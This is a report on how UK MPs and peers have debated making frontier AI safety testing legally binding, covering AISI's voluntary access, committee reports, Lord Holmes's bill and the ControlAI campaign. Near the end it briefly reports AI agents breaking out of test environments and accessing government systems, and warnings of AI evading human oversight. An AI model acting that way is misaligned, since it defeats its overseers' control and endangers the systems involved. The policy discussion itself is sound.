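# What UK MPs and peers have said about making frontier AI testing legally binding

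## Voluntary testing, the 2024 committee findings and the promise of a law

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of these models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before their developers release them. This testing is voluntary, and no UK law requires a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to let AISI test a model, wait for the results or act on them. Since early 2024, MPs and peers have debated whether testing should be required by law, and what such a law would require.

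Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the government had introduced no legislation on the subject, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

### Testing by consent

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created in 2023. Shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, two of the institute's leaders, gives 14 February 2025 as the date it took its present name.

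The testing arrangement dates from the summit, where nine developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to work with governments on testing their models for the most extreme risks before release. In evidence to MPs, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called this a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" just after telling them that no AI bill would come in that parliamentary session.

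*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by her department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out the new body's limits. The institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Companies would share information with it voluntarily. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It would run four kinds of evaluation: whether a model helps people who want to cause harm (with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, say), how it affects society, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it shows abilities that could lead to loss of human control. The department argued for a public tester because most such evaluations took place inside the companies, where nobody outside could check the results, and because some national security tests need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

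AISI can therefore ask for a model, test it, and tell the developer and ministers what it found, but it cannot insist on access, demand a fix or delay a launch. It had tested over 30 models on these terms by October 2025, according to a written answer that month from Kanishka Narayan, who had become AI minister in September. The answer is reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

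### What "binding" could mean

People who call for legally binding testing may want any of four different things:

- A duty to give access. The developer must let AISI examine a model, and refusing breaks the law.
- A duty to test and submit evidence. The developer must run safety tests, or hire someone to run them, and hand the results to the state before release. AISI might never touch the model.
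- A power to delay or block release. An authority can stop a launch when the evidence is bad or missing.
- Statutory footing for the tester. An Act of Parliament fixes AISI's existence and functions, so that ministers alone cannot abolish or repurpose it. This puts no obligation on any developer.

A bill could contain all four, but each can exist without the others. If AISI had a right of access but no power to stop a release, it could find that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the company could still lawfully release it. An authority that had the power to stop a release but no right of access would have to rely on the company's own account of its model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry accordingly listed model access, pre-release evidence and the power to stop as separate gaps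 in UK law.

An exchange in February 2026, during the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), showed how little power UK regulators have to block AI systems. Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block a system with serious risks in its design. He gave one example, the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and said most other regimes check compliance after release. She observed that Britain has no prior approval regime for AI like the one for medicines, and he did not contradict her.

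Parliament has limited means of changing this without the government. A select committee, a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both, takes evidence and makes recommendations. Ministers must respond, by convention within two months, but need not follow the recommendations. An MP or peer who is not a minister can propose a private member's bill, as Lord Holmes did with his AI (Regulation) Bill, but these rarely become law without government support. When the MP Alex Sobel prepared to present a bill against superintelligent AI in September 2026, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, judged it unlikely to pass for that reason, but noted that it showed the pressure for regulation. A debate cannot change the law, but it obliges a minister to state a position on the record, which critics can quote later.

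### The Lords committee of February 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston, reported in February 2024 on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee thought the talk of catastrophe was overdone, but it was early in asking for compulsory testing. According to the Society for Computers and Law, it called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and more attention to safety at the design stage.

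They also warned that government policy had become too narrowly focused on safety. They thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and distracted from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Much of what they wanted was economic: support for AI start-ups, more computing power, better skills, and an assessment of whether the state should have its own language model.

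The two positions can be reconciled. The peers thought catastrophic risks less likely than everyday ones but would not rule them out, and they worried that dangerous capabilities might spread quickly without early warning. A compulsory test for high-risk models alone addresses that worry while placing little burden on the rest of the industry, so people can support it without believing that AI threatens humanity. Of the four meanings, the peers were asking for a duty to test. A power to hold back a model that fails would go further.

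Donelan (2024) replied to Stowell on 17 April, agreeing that AI was bringing significant change. Her government's policy on compulsion, set out that February in its response to a consultation on AI regulation, was to wait.

### The Commons committee report of May 2024

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had run an inquiry into AI since October 2022, receiving more than 100 written submissions and hearing from 33 witnesses. Greg Clark, a Conservative, chaired the committee, whose eleven members included four from Labour and one from the Scottish National Party. In an interim report in August 2023, the committee had suggested a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" for that autumn. Ministers declined, and Donelan told the committee in December that every government would have to legislate eventually, but that hers did not want to rush and get it wrong.

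The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (HC 38), on 28 May 2024, during an election campaign. It addressed the report to the next government.

They were most concerned about AISI's access to unreleased models. Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, had told them that relying solely on the companies gave the government "pause for thought", partly because the companies were rushing to market and partly because they would be "marking their own homework". Independent testing was meant to address this. But when MPs asked Donelan in the Commons in April 2024 which unreleased models AISI would test, she did not confirm any. The same month, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. In May, AISI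 published results for five models, all already publicly available.

This evidence is thin, consisting of one press report and a minister's silence. The committee treated it cautiously, writing that the lack of access, "if true", would undermine AISI's mission and public trust. "Yet to grant access" also doesn't necessarily mean that a company refused, since it may have had no new model ready. To establish what had happened, the committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and disclose whether developers had made changes as a result or had declined to. It also asked for a list of the models AISI could not access, with reasons. If any developer had refused access, in breach of what it had reportedly agreed at Bletchley, the committee wanted the government to name it and publish the developer's justification.

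This rested on a broader argument for testing. Many AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can fully trace why a neural network gives the answer it gives. Public policy normally depends on being able to examine the reasons for a decision, but a model's reasons may be unknowable even when its predictions are very good. The members doubted that a human supervisor could always compensate for this. They advised accepting that some models will stay unexplainable and concentrating on checking their outputs. That makes testing more important, because it has to substitute for inspecting the reasoning. The argument doesn't settle who should test, or whether the developer should have a choice.

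The committee said the next government "should stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation" if the current approach, which relied on the activity of existing regulators, existing law and voluntary commitments by leading developers, proved "insufficient to address current and potential future harms". It asked the government to define "insufficient" by publishing the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's measured performance or the computing power used to train it. Ministers would then report to Parliament every quarter on whether developments had met those criteria.

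The committee quoted the Sunak government's own test for legislating on the most capable models. The government would do so if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had found targeted measures that would help, if it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. If the Politico story was accurate, three of the nine companies had not delivered six months after Bletchley, which bears directly on the condition about confidence. The committee could have used this to argue for a duty to give access, but did not.

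HC 38 asked for more testing of outputs, the names of companies that refused, and readiness to legislate if voluntary methods failed. It did not ask for compulsory testing, and its requests went less far than the Lords committee's.

The members considered two foreign examples of binding rules. The first was the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and subject them to simulated attacks. The members noted criticism of the Act as top-down and prescriptive. The second was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which placed testing and reporting requirements on developers above a threshold of computing power, although the members summarised it as binding only federal bodies. They concluded that both approaches had downsides and that the UK was entitled to its own.

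### The promise and its lapse

Labour's 2024 manifesto went further than the committee had asked, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" with no condition that voluntary methods fail first. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned bills, was more cautious, committing ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* quotes both passages. Neither mentions testing, and both are consistent with a law imposing any of the duties on developers described above.

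Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, was more specific. He noted that voluntary codes governed frontier AI, said that Labour would put these on a statutory footing, and promised to "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data". That duty to submit evidence would not give AISI the right to examine a model for itself. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* later cited Kyle's remarks in criticising his government.

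The government's reply to HC 38 appeared on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary and would shortly consult on it, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The law would be "highly targeted", and what it would put on a "statutory footing" was now AISI itself. Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary, quotes the stated purpose as strengthening AISI's "role leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". The reply also promised binding requirements on developers, but on this wording a permanent AISI would still have needed their consent to see a model. Officials were still working on access agreements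 with the companies.

Ministers did not meet the request to name developers. Whittaker reports in *Governance of AI* that they said many details of AISI's work were commercially sensitive and could not be published. When access is voluntary, confidentiality may well be a condition of getting it. But the secrecy meant Parliament could not learn whether the voluntary system had failed in the way the committee feared, which it needed to know to judge whether it was time to legislate.

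Kyle had said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year, and Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who now chaired the science committee, had understood that a bill was "coming soon". TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* then reported that she doubted this. Her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the absence of a bill was connected to attacks on European AI regulation by the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, and Elon Musk. The government officially maintained its promise. On 8 July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark, in a written answer on Parallel Parliament to a question about mandatory pre-deployment testing, said the government would bring forward AI legislation and deliver on the manifesto.

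The promise of a law was fading by the end of 2025. Early in December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which credits the story to Politico. At the human rights inquiry in February 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan, Kendall's minister, whether he planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. He answered that its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had "seen no reason" to reform its design, but that he would keep the matter under review. The next month Hersey (2026) reported in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that Narayan thought AISI needed no additional statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong.

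Narayan's argument depends on AISI having good access to models, which outsiders had little way to check. Weeks earlier, asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, he had replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament). He was more forthcoming on 8 July 2026, when he told MPs that AISI received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). If so, two of the three companies that Politico had listed as withholding access in 2024 had since provided it, which counts in favour of the voluntary system. He did not name Meta, the third. Even "unparalleled" access may be inadequate, because the word only compares AISI with testers in other countries,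 who may not have enough access either.

The 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill. In the Commons on 20 May, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan described the government's approach as building expertise in AISI, developing an AI assurance industry and "ensuring robust regulation at the point of use". Regulation at the point of use means that each sector's regulator oversees the AI used in that sector, and it places no duties on model developers. This is close to the reverse of the manifesto pledge. Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, but Rough describes those powers as mainly about illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used them by October.

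Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026. He had not introduced a bill. Narayan did not rule out legislation when he gave evidence in July. Starmer's successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, then abolished the technology department, which had promised the consultation and the law. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had still not decided where parts of the department would go.

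## Lord Holmes's Bill and the Lords debates on who should regulate

While ministers put off their own bill, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, got his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill through the House of Lords. It would have set up a general AI regulator. Very little in it concerned frontier models, and it would not have made AISI's tests compulsory.

### The Bill, clause by clause

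Holmes introduced the Bill on 22 November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley summit. The Bill has nine clauses (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*).

Clause 1 would require the Secretary of State to create an AI Authority with eleven functions. The Authority would make sure that other regulators take account of AI and do so consistently. It would also look for gaps between their responsibilities and coordinate a review of existing law on matters such as product safety and privacy. Its other functions include monitoring risks across the economy and accrediting independent auditors. Holmes told the Lords that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024).

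Clause 2 lists principles to which the Authority "must have regard". Some, such as safety, fairness and accountability, come from the Sunak government's 2023 white paper on AI. Another is that any business which develops, deploys or uses AI should "test it thoroughly and transparently". This is the closest the Bill comes to a testing rule, but it binds only the Authority, which would have to consider it.

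Clause 3 has the Authority work with regulators on "sandboxes", which let a business try a new product on real customers, on a small scale and with safeguards. These trials test a commercial idea, unlike AISI's search for dangerous capabilities.

Under clause 4, ministers would have to make regulations requiring every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI officer, responsible for its safe, ethical and unbiased use. Companies would include the officer's name and activities in their reporting.

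Clause 5 has the most substantial duties, which ministers would again impose by regulation:

- Anyone involved in training AI must give the Authority a record of all third-party data and intellectual property used, and assure it that they had informed consent and complied with copyright.
- Anyone supplying a product or service involving AI must give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels and a chance to refuse consent in advance.
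- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must let third parties accredited by the Authority audit its "processes and systems".

One of the remaining clauses covers public engagement, and Holmes called it "probably the most important clause". The others define AI in deliberately broad terms, provide a power to create offences and fines, and extend the Bill to the whole of the UK.

If these provisions were in force and OpenAI wanted to release a new model in Britain, it would need an AI officer, a data record lodged with the Authority, and labels for its customers. The Bill would not require the company to test the model for dangerous capabilities, show anyone the results or wait for permission, and it does not mention AISI.

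The audit duty comes closest to a duty to give access, since a company's "systems" could well include an unreleased model. But the clause sets no deadline for the audit, no standard that a model must meet, and no consequence if the auditors find something alarming. It also has no threshold, so an employer that sorts CVs with AI would have the same duty as Anthropic, with only a general principle of proportionality to lighten the burden.

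The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) called Lord Holmes's bill a "framework bill" and warned that ministers could use regulations to rewrite the Authority's functions and principles, or dissolve it. Such regulations would have needed the approval of both Houses, but not a new Act. Much would therefore have depended on the minister of the day, who could have abolished the Authority or perhaps given it a role in testing frontier models.

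### The front benches in 2024

At second reading on 22 March 2024, Holmes based his argument mainly on everyday harms. He asked peers to imagine an AI system wrongly rejecting them for a job, a loan or a liver transplant. He said the Bletchley summit had understandably focused on safety and Parliament now had to deal with everything else. But at third reading he objected to the arrangement AISI depends on, calling it strange that the summit had produced "only a voluntary code, rather than something statutory", according to Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading*.

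Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, opposed his colleague's Bill. Like Donelan, he said a law would come eventually but should not be rushed, and he accepted that developers of the most capable systems might need binding duties. He said premature measures could be ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. He preferred existing regulators to apply the white paper's principles, with a coordinating team in the technology department. He thought it was too soon to require AI officers and that nobody had shown labelling worked at scale.

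Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats, called the Bill "a really good start". He wanted rules for both developers and adopters of AI, and international agreement on standards for testing and audit. He did not ask for a state body to test models before release.

Labour's front bench said the most of the three about frontier developers. Baroness Twycross, standing in for Lord Leong, promised that Labour "will require safety reports from the companies developing frontier AI". She rejected the argument that legislation was premature and said that self-regulation was "simply not enough". She was more guarded about Holmes's Bill, welcoming its principles but remaining "open-minded" about the solution. Leong warned on 10 May that the most powerful models, left unchecked, could help terrorists to build weapons. He said a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation"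 and establish a regulatory innovation office. Like Kyle's proposal on safety data, the safety reports Twycross promised would require companies to submit evidence but would not create a right of access.

The Lords dropped the Bill's committee stage on 24 April because no peer had tabled an amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*. They passed the Bill at third reading on 10 May and sent it to the Commons. Twelve days later Sunak called an election, and the Bill fell when Parliament dissolved on 30 May, a date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill including AI labelling obligations*. In *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election*, Holmes described the Bill as "teed up for its passage through the Commons". That was optimistic, since Camrose had just told the Lords that the government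 did not support the Bill.

Holmes reintroduced the Bill on 4 March 2025. Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?* says the text was the same as in 2023, so it still took no account of AISI, which by then had been testing models for over a year. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records its first reading that day but no later stage. A private member's bill lapses when the parliamentary session ends, and a new session opened on 13 May 2026.

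By then Labour had moved a long way from what it said in opposition. It opened the Regulatory Innovation Office in 2024, which fulfilled half of Leong's promise. On the other half, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Holmes in April 2025 that the government "remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When Holmes asked again that November, Baroness Lloyd of Effra reminded him that AI was already regulated (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). This was close to Camrose's earlier position, which Twycross had attacked.

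### The case for binding rules in June 2026

Holmes returned to the subject on 4 June 2026 with a Question for Short Debate, a format that ends without a vote. He asked ministers for their view of the case for a cross-sector AI bill. The debate took less than an hour and most speakers had about two minutes, so they had little time to support their claims. Parallel Parliament (2026) has the transcript.

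Speakers repeatedly mentioned two recent events. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model with such strong cyber capabilities that the company gave it only to selected partners. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI two days before the debate.

Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked her own government whether it would regulate at the point of development and "mandate pre-deployment testing of high-risk AI, as the US has now done". She described the US order as "compelling" developers to submit new frontier models for review. Lord Taylor of Warwick, who belongs to no party group, understood the order to be voluntary. He asked the minister to follow Trump's policy but go a step further and make a UK clearing house for new models "mandatory, not voluntary".

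Taylor was right that the American scheme is voluntary. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design "a voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section on this framework authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Taylor was wrong about the order's "clearinghouse", which coordinates the finding and fixing of software vulnerabilities and is separate from the scheme for vetting models.

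So Alexander had no American precedent for compulsion. The order gave the US roughly what the UK already had, a government tester that depends on consent, though the American assessments are narrower and cover only cyber capabilities. Separately, she compared AI to nuclear technology, which also has both civilian and military uses, and pointed out that early nuclear research took place in government laboratories, whereas private companies are developing AI. Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer, noted a limit to that comparison in the same debate. He said nuclear inspection works because building a bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities, and that it is harder to control people who make viruses or commit cybercrime. A testing law could cover a company that sells its models openly, but it would do little about a developer working in secret.

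Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who had joined the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding regulation, asked why ministers had dropped the promise in the 2024 King's Speech. He argued that Mythos had exposed risks that originate during development, and that although Anthropic had chosen not to release it to the public, "a more blindly profit-driven company" might choose otherwise. The Bishop of Hereford also wanted the UK to agree guardrails on development with other countries. Neither said whether developers should have to run tests, submit reports or hold a licence.

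Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that would assess advanced models before and after deployment and advise both government and Parliament. He said AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, but that a future government that shared Trump's view of AI governance could repurpose it or shut it down overnight because it was only a unit within a department. The bill did not come up in the ballot that allots debating time.

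Tarassenko mentioned no power to compel access, but he envisaged a power to block. He said Anthropic was predicting a better than even chance that AI would be improving itself by 2028. By then, he wanted AISI to be able to advise whether AI designed by AI was safe to use or should be banned in Britain. Ministers could act on that advice with "Henry VIII powers", which let them change Acts of Parliament by regulation. This is in tension with his reason for the bill, which was to put AISI out of reach of a future government he distrusted, because that government would still decide whether to act on AISI's findings.

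### The case for less, or for waiting

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew the opposite lesson from Mythos. Anthropic had referred the model to AISI without any law requiring it, and he thought this showed that companies "have a commercial incentive to prioritise safety". The episode shows that AISI can get access to a very capable model by consent, but the commercial motive is Young's inference, and one company's caution is weak evidence about its competitors. A legal duty matters most for a company that would otherwise refuse access. Watson, however, did not name a company that had behaved as he feared.

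Young also argued that red tape favours "well-resourced incumbents who can afford compliance departments" over small newcomers. Baroness Stowell had similarly warned in 2024 that regulation might raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in the large technology companies, according to Birketts' *Unpacking the UK's approach to AI regulation*. Her committee had just called for mandatory tests of high-risk models, so she evidently did not think the objection ruled out all legal duties. The objection applies well to the Holmes Bill, under which even the smallest start-up would need an AI officer and have to admit auditors. It applies much less to a law covering only "the handful of companies" in Labour's manifesto, because those companies are the incumbents. A newcomer would face the compliance cost only once it had its own frontier model, and by then it would have spent heavily on training.

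Lord Markham, speaking from the Conservative front bench, argued that Britain would be tying its hands unless every country and every terrorist group signed up to the same rules. He said AI was "a winner-takes-all world" and recalled how a small, technologically advanced Spanish army had defeated the much larger Aztec one. This is a serious argument against slowing British defence research, but a weaker one against testing commercial models before their release in the UK, since that duty would fall on American developers as well as British ones. The duty would not bind a hostile state, but Markham himself listed "imparting dangerous knowledge on biological and other weaponry" among the things that definitely need controls, and pre-release tests check for that. Terrorists could use a model on general sale without signing up to any rules.

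Another version of the argument is based on Britain's dependence on foreign companies. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests because acting alone might restrict Britain's access to technology developed overseas. On this view, developers might respond to such a law by releasing their models elsewhere but not in Britain.

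Lord Harper, another Conservative, wanted a short Act giving existing regulators a duty to adopt a set of AI principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. He opposed a single AI regulator and praised AISI as something Britain was already doing well. His Act would leave AISI's powers unchanged and put no duty on frontier developers.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, also a Conservative, doubted that individual regulators could settle the moral and social questions on their own. She asked for a commission like the Warnock committee, which examined human fertilisation and embryology in the 1980s, followed by a Green Paper and a White Paper. She did not mean this as an excuse for delay, and said that doing nothing was "really dangerous" and could end as social media had, with great harm followed by calls for a ban. Still, her process would take time, and Tarassenko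 was working to a date of 2028. Parliament could pass a narrow law on access to frontier models while a commission considered the rest, though nobody in the debate suggested this.

### Regulation at the point of use

Lloyd, replying for the government, said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by regulators who already understand their sectors, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The government had written to 19 of these regulators in January, asking for plans to enable safe AI innovation. Harper pressed her on why Labour had abandoned its original commitment to legislate, and she gave the same reason. Holmes then asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd answered that consistency had to be balanced against context, but did not say who would act there.

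For many uses of AI this is a reasonable policy. A medicines regulator is better placed than a general AI authority to judge a tool that predicts drug interactions. Most of Holmes's examples, such as the rejected job applicant, are harms that arise when AI is used. On these, his disagreement with Lloyd is about gaps and consistency in regulation.

Alexander and Watson had asked about risks that arise earlier, which the policy does not cover. That November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that AI agents had "broken out of test environments" and accessed government systems. When an agent escapes while its developer is still testing it, no bank or hospital has adopted it, so the financial and health regulators have nothing to supervise. The policy also fails to cover some harms after release. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a biological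 weapon does not work in a regulated sector, and the best chance to prevent the harm is before the model goes on sale.

Lloyd's point about early risks was that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a model, but it supports testing at the point of development, where Alexander wanted the rules to apply. Lloyd did not say whether the government would make the tests mandatory, and she answered Tarassenko's proposal only with a commitment to fund AISI. Her word "most" also left room for exceptions, such as the most powerful models, which Labour's manifesto had promised to regulate.

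On 16 July a peer told the minister that AISI had no powers to compel companies to engage with it. The minister replied that "context-specific regulation" was best and that the government would act if it found gaps, according to Parallel Parliament. By October the government seemed to have found a gap. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical account, reports that the government tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models.

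## The ControlAI statement on superintelligent AI and its signatories

Lord Watson, who spoke in favour of binding rules in the June 2026 debate, is one of more than 125 politicians who have signed a statement by ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, meaning hypothetical AI that exceeds human intellectual ability in all areas. The list of signatories is good evidence that many parliamentarians want binding rules for the most powerful models, but much weaker evidence that they want compulsory testing.

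### The campaign and its statement

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). The group began approaching British politicians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. According to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, about three staff wrote to politicians they did not know, briefed them one at a time on the risk of human extinction, and asked them to support the statement publicly. They held more than 160 meetings, and about half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed. Emails from the public brought in perhaps five to ten more. Both writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, which they declare as a conflict of interest. Some of their figures come from ControlAI.

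ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A politician can agree that they said this without sharing their fear. The statement then says that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, boosts growth, innovation and public services. It predicts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by saying that Britain can have the benefits and limit the dangers if it keeps its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a reference to Labour's manifesto.

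The third sentence is about systems that nobody has built, and the fourth is about the most powerful systems that exist at any given time. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could still sign because they want Labour to keep its promise. The statement does not mention testing, AISI or a ban on superintelligence. A law requiring developers to give AISI access to their models would satisfy it, but so would one that only required them to publish plans for shutting a model down.

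### Who signed, and why

ControlAI had more than 100 signatories by 9 December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The latest dated figure is "more than 125", on 30 July, from Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

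In May, ControlAI's website listed 44 MPs among the statement's signatories. In the 2024 election, 25 of them stood for Labour, five for the Scottish National Party, four each for Plaid Cymru and the Greens, three for the Conservatives, one for the Liberal Democrats, and one each for the Northern Irish parties Alliance and the SDLP. None stood for Reform UK. The support is cross-party, but only a small share of MPs from the parties that could form a government have signed. Labour, for example, won more than 400 seats. The peers who signed include two bishops and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service.

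Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, compared superintelligent AI to nuclear weapons and called it potentially "the most perilous technological development" in history. He feared that without coordinated safeguards, countries and companies would race each other for advantage. Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, was struck that the people who built the technology were issuing the warnings while governments lagged far behind. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, also gave Ahmed an economic reason. She said Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and she wanted serious investment in British AI alongside "guardrails".

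Viscount Camrose, who signed the statement, opposed Lord Holmes's Bill in 2024 as the Conservative AI minister because he thought legislation was premature. By December 2025, TechRepublic reported, he was arguing that the law should explicitly regulate systems that pose existential risks, and require off-switches, ways to retrain a model, and independent oversight. This was only a partial reversal, because as a minister he had already accepted that developers of the most capable systems might eventually need binding duties. His view of the timing seems to have changed, since the statement asks the government to keep its promise without waiting for more evidence. But speaking for the Conservatives in January 2026, he said that "national approaches alone will not work" and asked for an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence rather than a British testing law.

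### What a signature shows

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged its recruitment to be among the fastest and cheapest. That depends on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. If about 46 MPs signed in 16 months, the rate was roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour, which asks politicians to back a Climate and Nature Bill, won 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is the same rate. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the EU, signed up 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI did have a harder start, because few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024, whereas Euroscepticism already had a following in Parliament and the press.

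The comparison also classes ControlAI's request as a high commitment. That rating seems too high for a statement that names no bill. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign persuaded 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign a motion that committed them to little, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. Signatures can lead to a law, but only about 7% of MPs have signed ControlAI's statement.

None of the signatories has had to vote on a testing law. The nearest thing to a test of their support came in March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement by May. Some signatories may have supported the amendment without co-sponsoring it.

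Signatories also want different laws. Berger has asked for independent testing, Camrose stresses global standards, and Sobel wants a criminal ban. Lord Tarassenko, who has made one of the clearest proposals for compulsory access to models, was not on ControlAI's list in May. The number of signatories could therefore be higher or lower than the number of parliamentarians who would vote for a testing law.

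### The debates on superintelligence

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative signatory, opened a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 by citing a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Kidron, a crossbench signatory, wanted "greater autonomy and power for the AI Security Institute". She was at least as worried about the state's growing dependence on American systems that it could not inspect or stop using.

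Lord Leong, now answering for the government, repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, another signatory, interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI has several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out at which of them to regulate. He conceded more than ministers usually do, since they normally treat that question as settled.

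Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists an oral question on superintelligence that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour signatory, asked on 26 January. Three days later he led a debate on an international moratorium. He pointed out that countries had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s. The Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster, both signatories, supported him. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would probably obstruct it.

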